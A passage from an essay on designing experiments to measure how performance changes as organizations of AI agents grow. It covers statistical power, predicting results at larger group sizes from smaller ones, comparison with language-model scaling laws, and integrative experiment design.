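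A large AI company could afford this experiment, but the estimates would be imprecise. With a standard deviation of 20 points, 320 runs could detect an average performance loss of about 6 points. The smallest detectable effect doubles with each factor added to the comparison. It is 13 points for a difference in the loss between small and large groups, 25 points for a change in that difference between short and long projects, and 50 points for a difference in that change between weak and strong models. Adding runs would improve precision slowly. Distinguishing a 64% success rate from 66% with unpaired runs of 300 Fable agents working for 24 hours would cost around $750 million.

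### Predicting the next size up

A cheaper approach is to predict the cost in a large organization from smaller ones and then check the prediction. Experimenters would measure the cost with 10, 30 and 90 agents, fit a curve, and publish its prediction for 270 agents, with a margin of error, before running the larger groups. If the prediction holds, they can add the new result to the fit and predict the cost for 810. This tests whether costs in small organizations predict costs in large ones, which is what an operator needs to know, but it doesn't estimate every interaction separately.

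Suppose the measured costs at the first three sizes are 2, 3 and 4.5 points. A curve that multiplies the cost by 1.5 each time the group triples in size fits them exactly, and a curve that adds 1.25 points each time fits almost as well.

| Agents | Multiplying curve | Adding curve |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 810 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

At 270 agents, an experiment would need a margin of error well under a point to tell the curves apart. The experimenters should therefore test the prediction against a simple alternative, such as no change from the cost at 90 agents, and say in advance which results would count against the prediction.

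Companies that train language models routinely make predictions of this kind. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. The method works well partly because researchers can measure loss on a huge amount of text with very little noise, and because they can vary the computing power by a factor of thousands. Scores for agents' projects are much noisier, and going from 10 agents to 810 is only an 81-fold increase. The organization may also change how it works as it grows, for example by adding a layer of managers, and a curve fitted to smaller groups wouldn't reflect the effect of that change.

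When Kim and colleagues tested their equation on three newer models, its predictions for the groups of agents were off by 6.1 percentage points on average. They call this well calibrated, but the equation chose the wrong architecture for every model. Predicting 43% for every group would have given an average error of only 4.3 points, though nobody could have picked that number in advance. When scores differ this little, a small average error doesn't show that the equation can choose the right architecture.

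In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024), Almaatouq and colleagues argue that social and behavioral scientists usually test one theory at a time under one set of conditions and assume that later work will combine the results, which it often fails to do. They propose integrative experiment design, in which researchers define the whole range of possible experiments, run many that are spread across it, and judge theories by how well they predict the rest. Research on agent topologies also produces results that are hard to combine, because nearly every study uses its own tasks, models, group sizes and debate rules. With a common set of conditions, one laboratory could test six agents on short questions and another could test 300 agents on a compiler, and both results would help to fit the same curve.

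Musslick objects that this approach can commit researchers to a fixed range of experiments before they know which conditions matter. The history of agent research supports the objection, because a range based on the first debate experiments would have included the number of agents, the links between them and the number of rounds, but probably not shared files, which those debates didn't have. Before fixing the conditions, researchers could run a few large projects and record what the agents read and whom they rely on.
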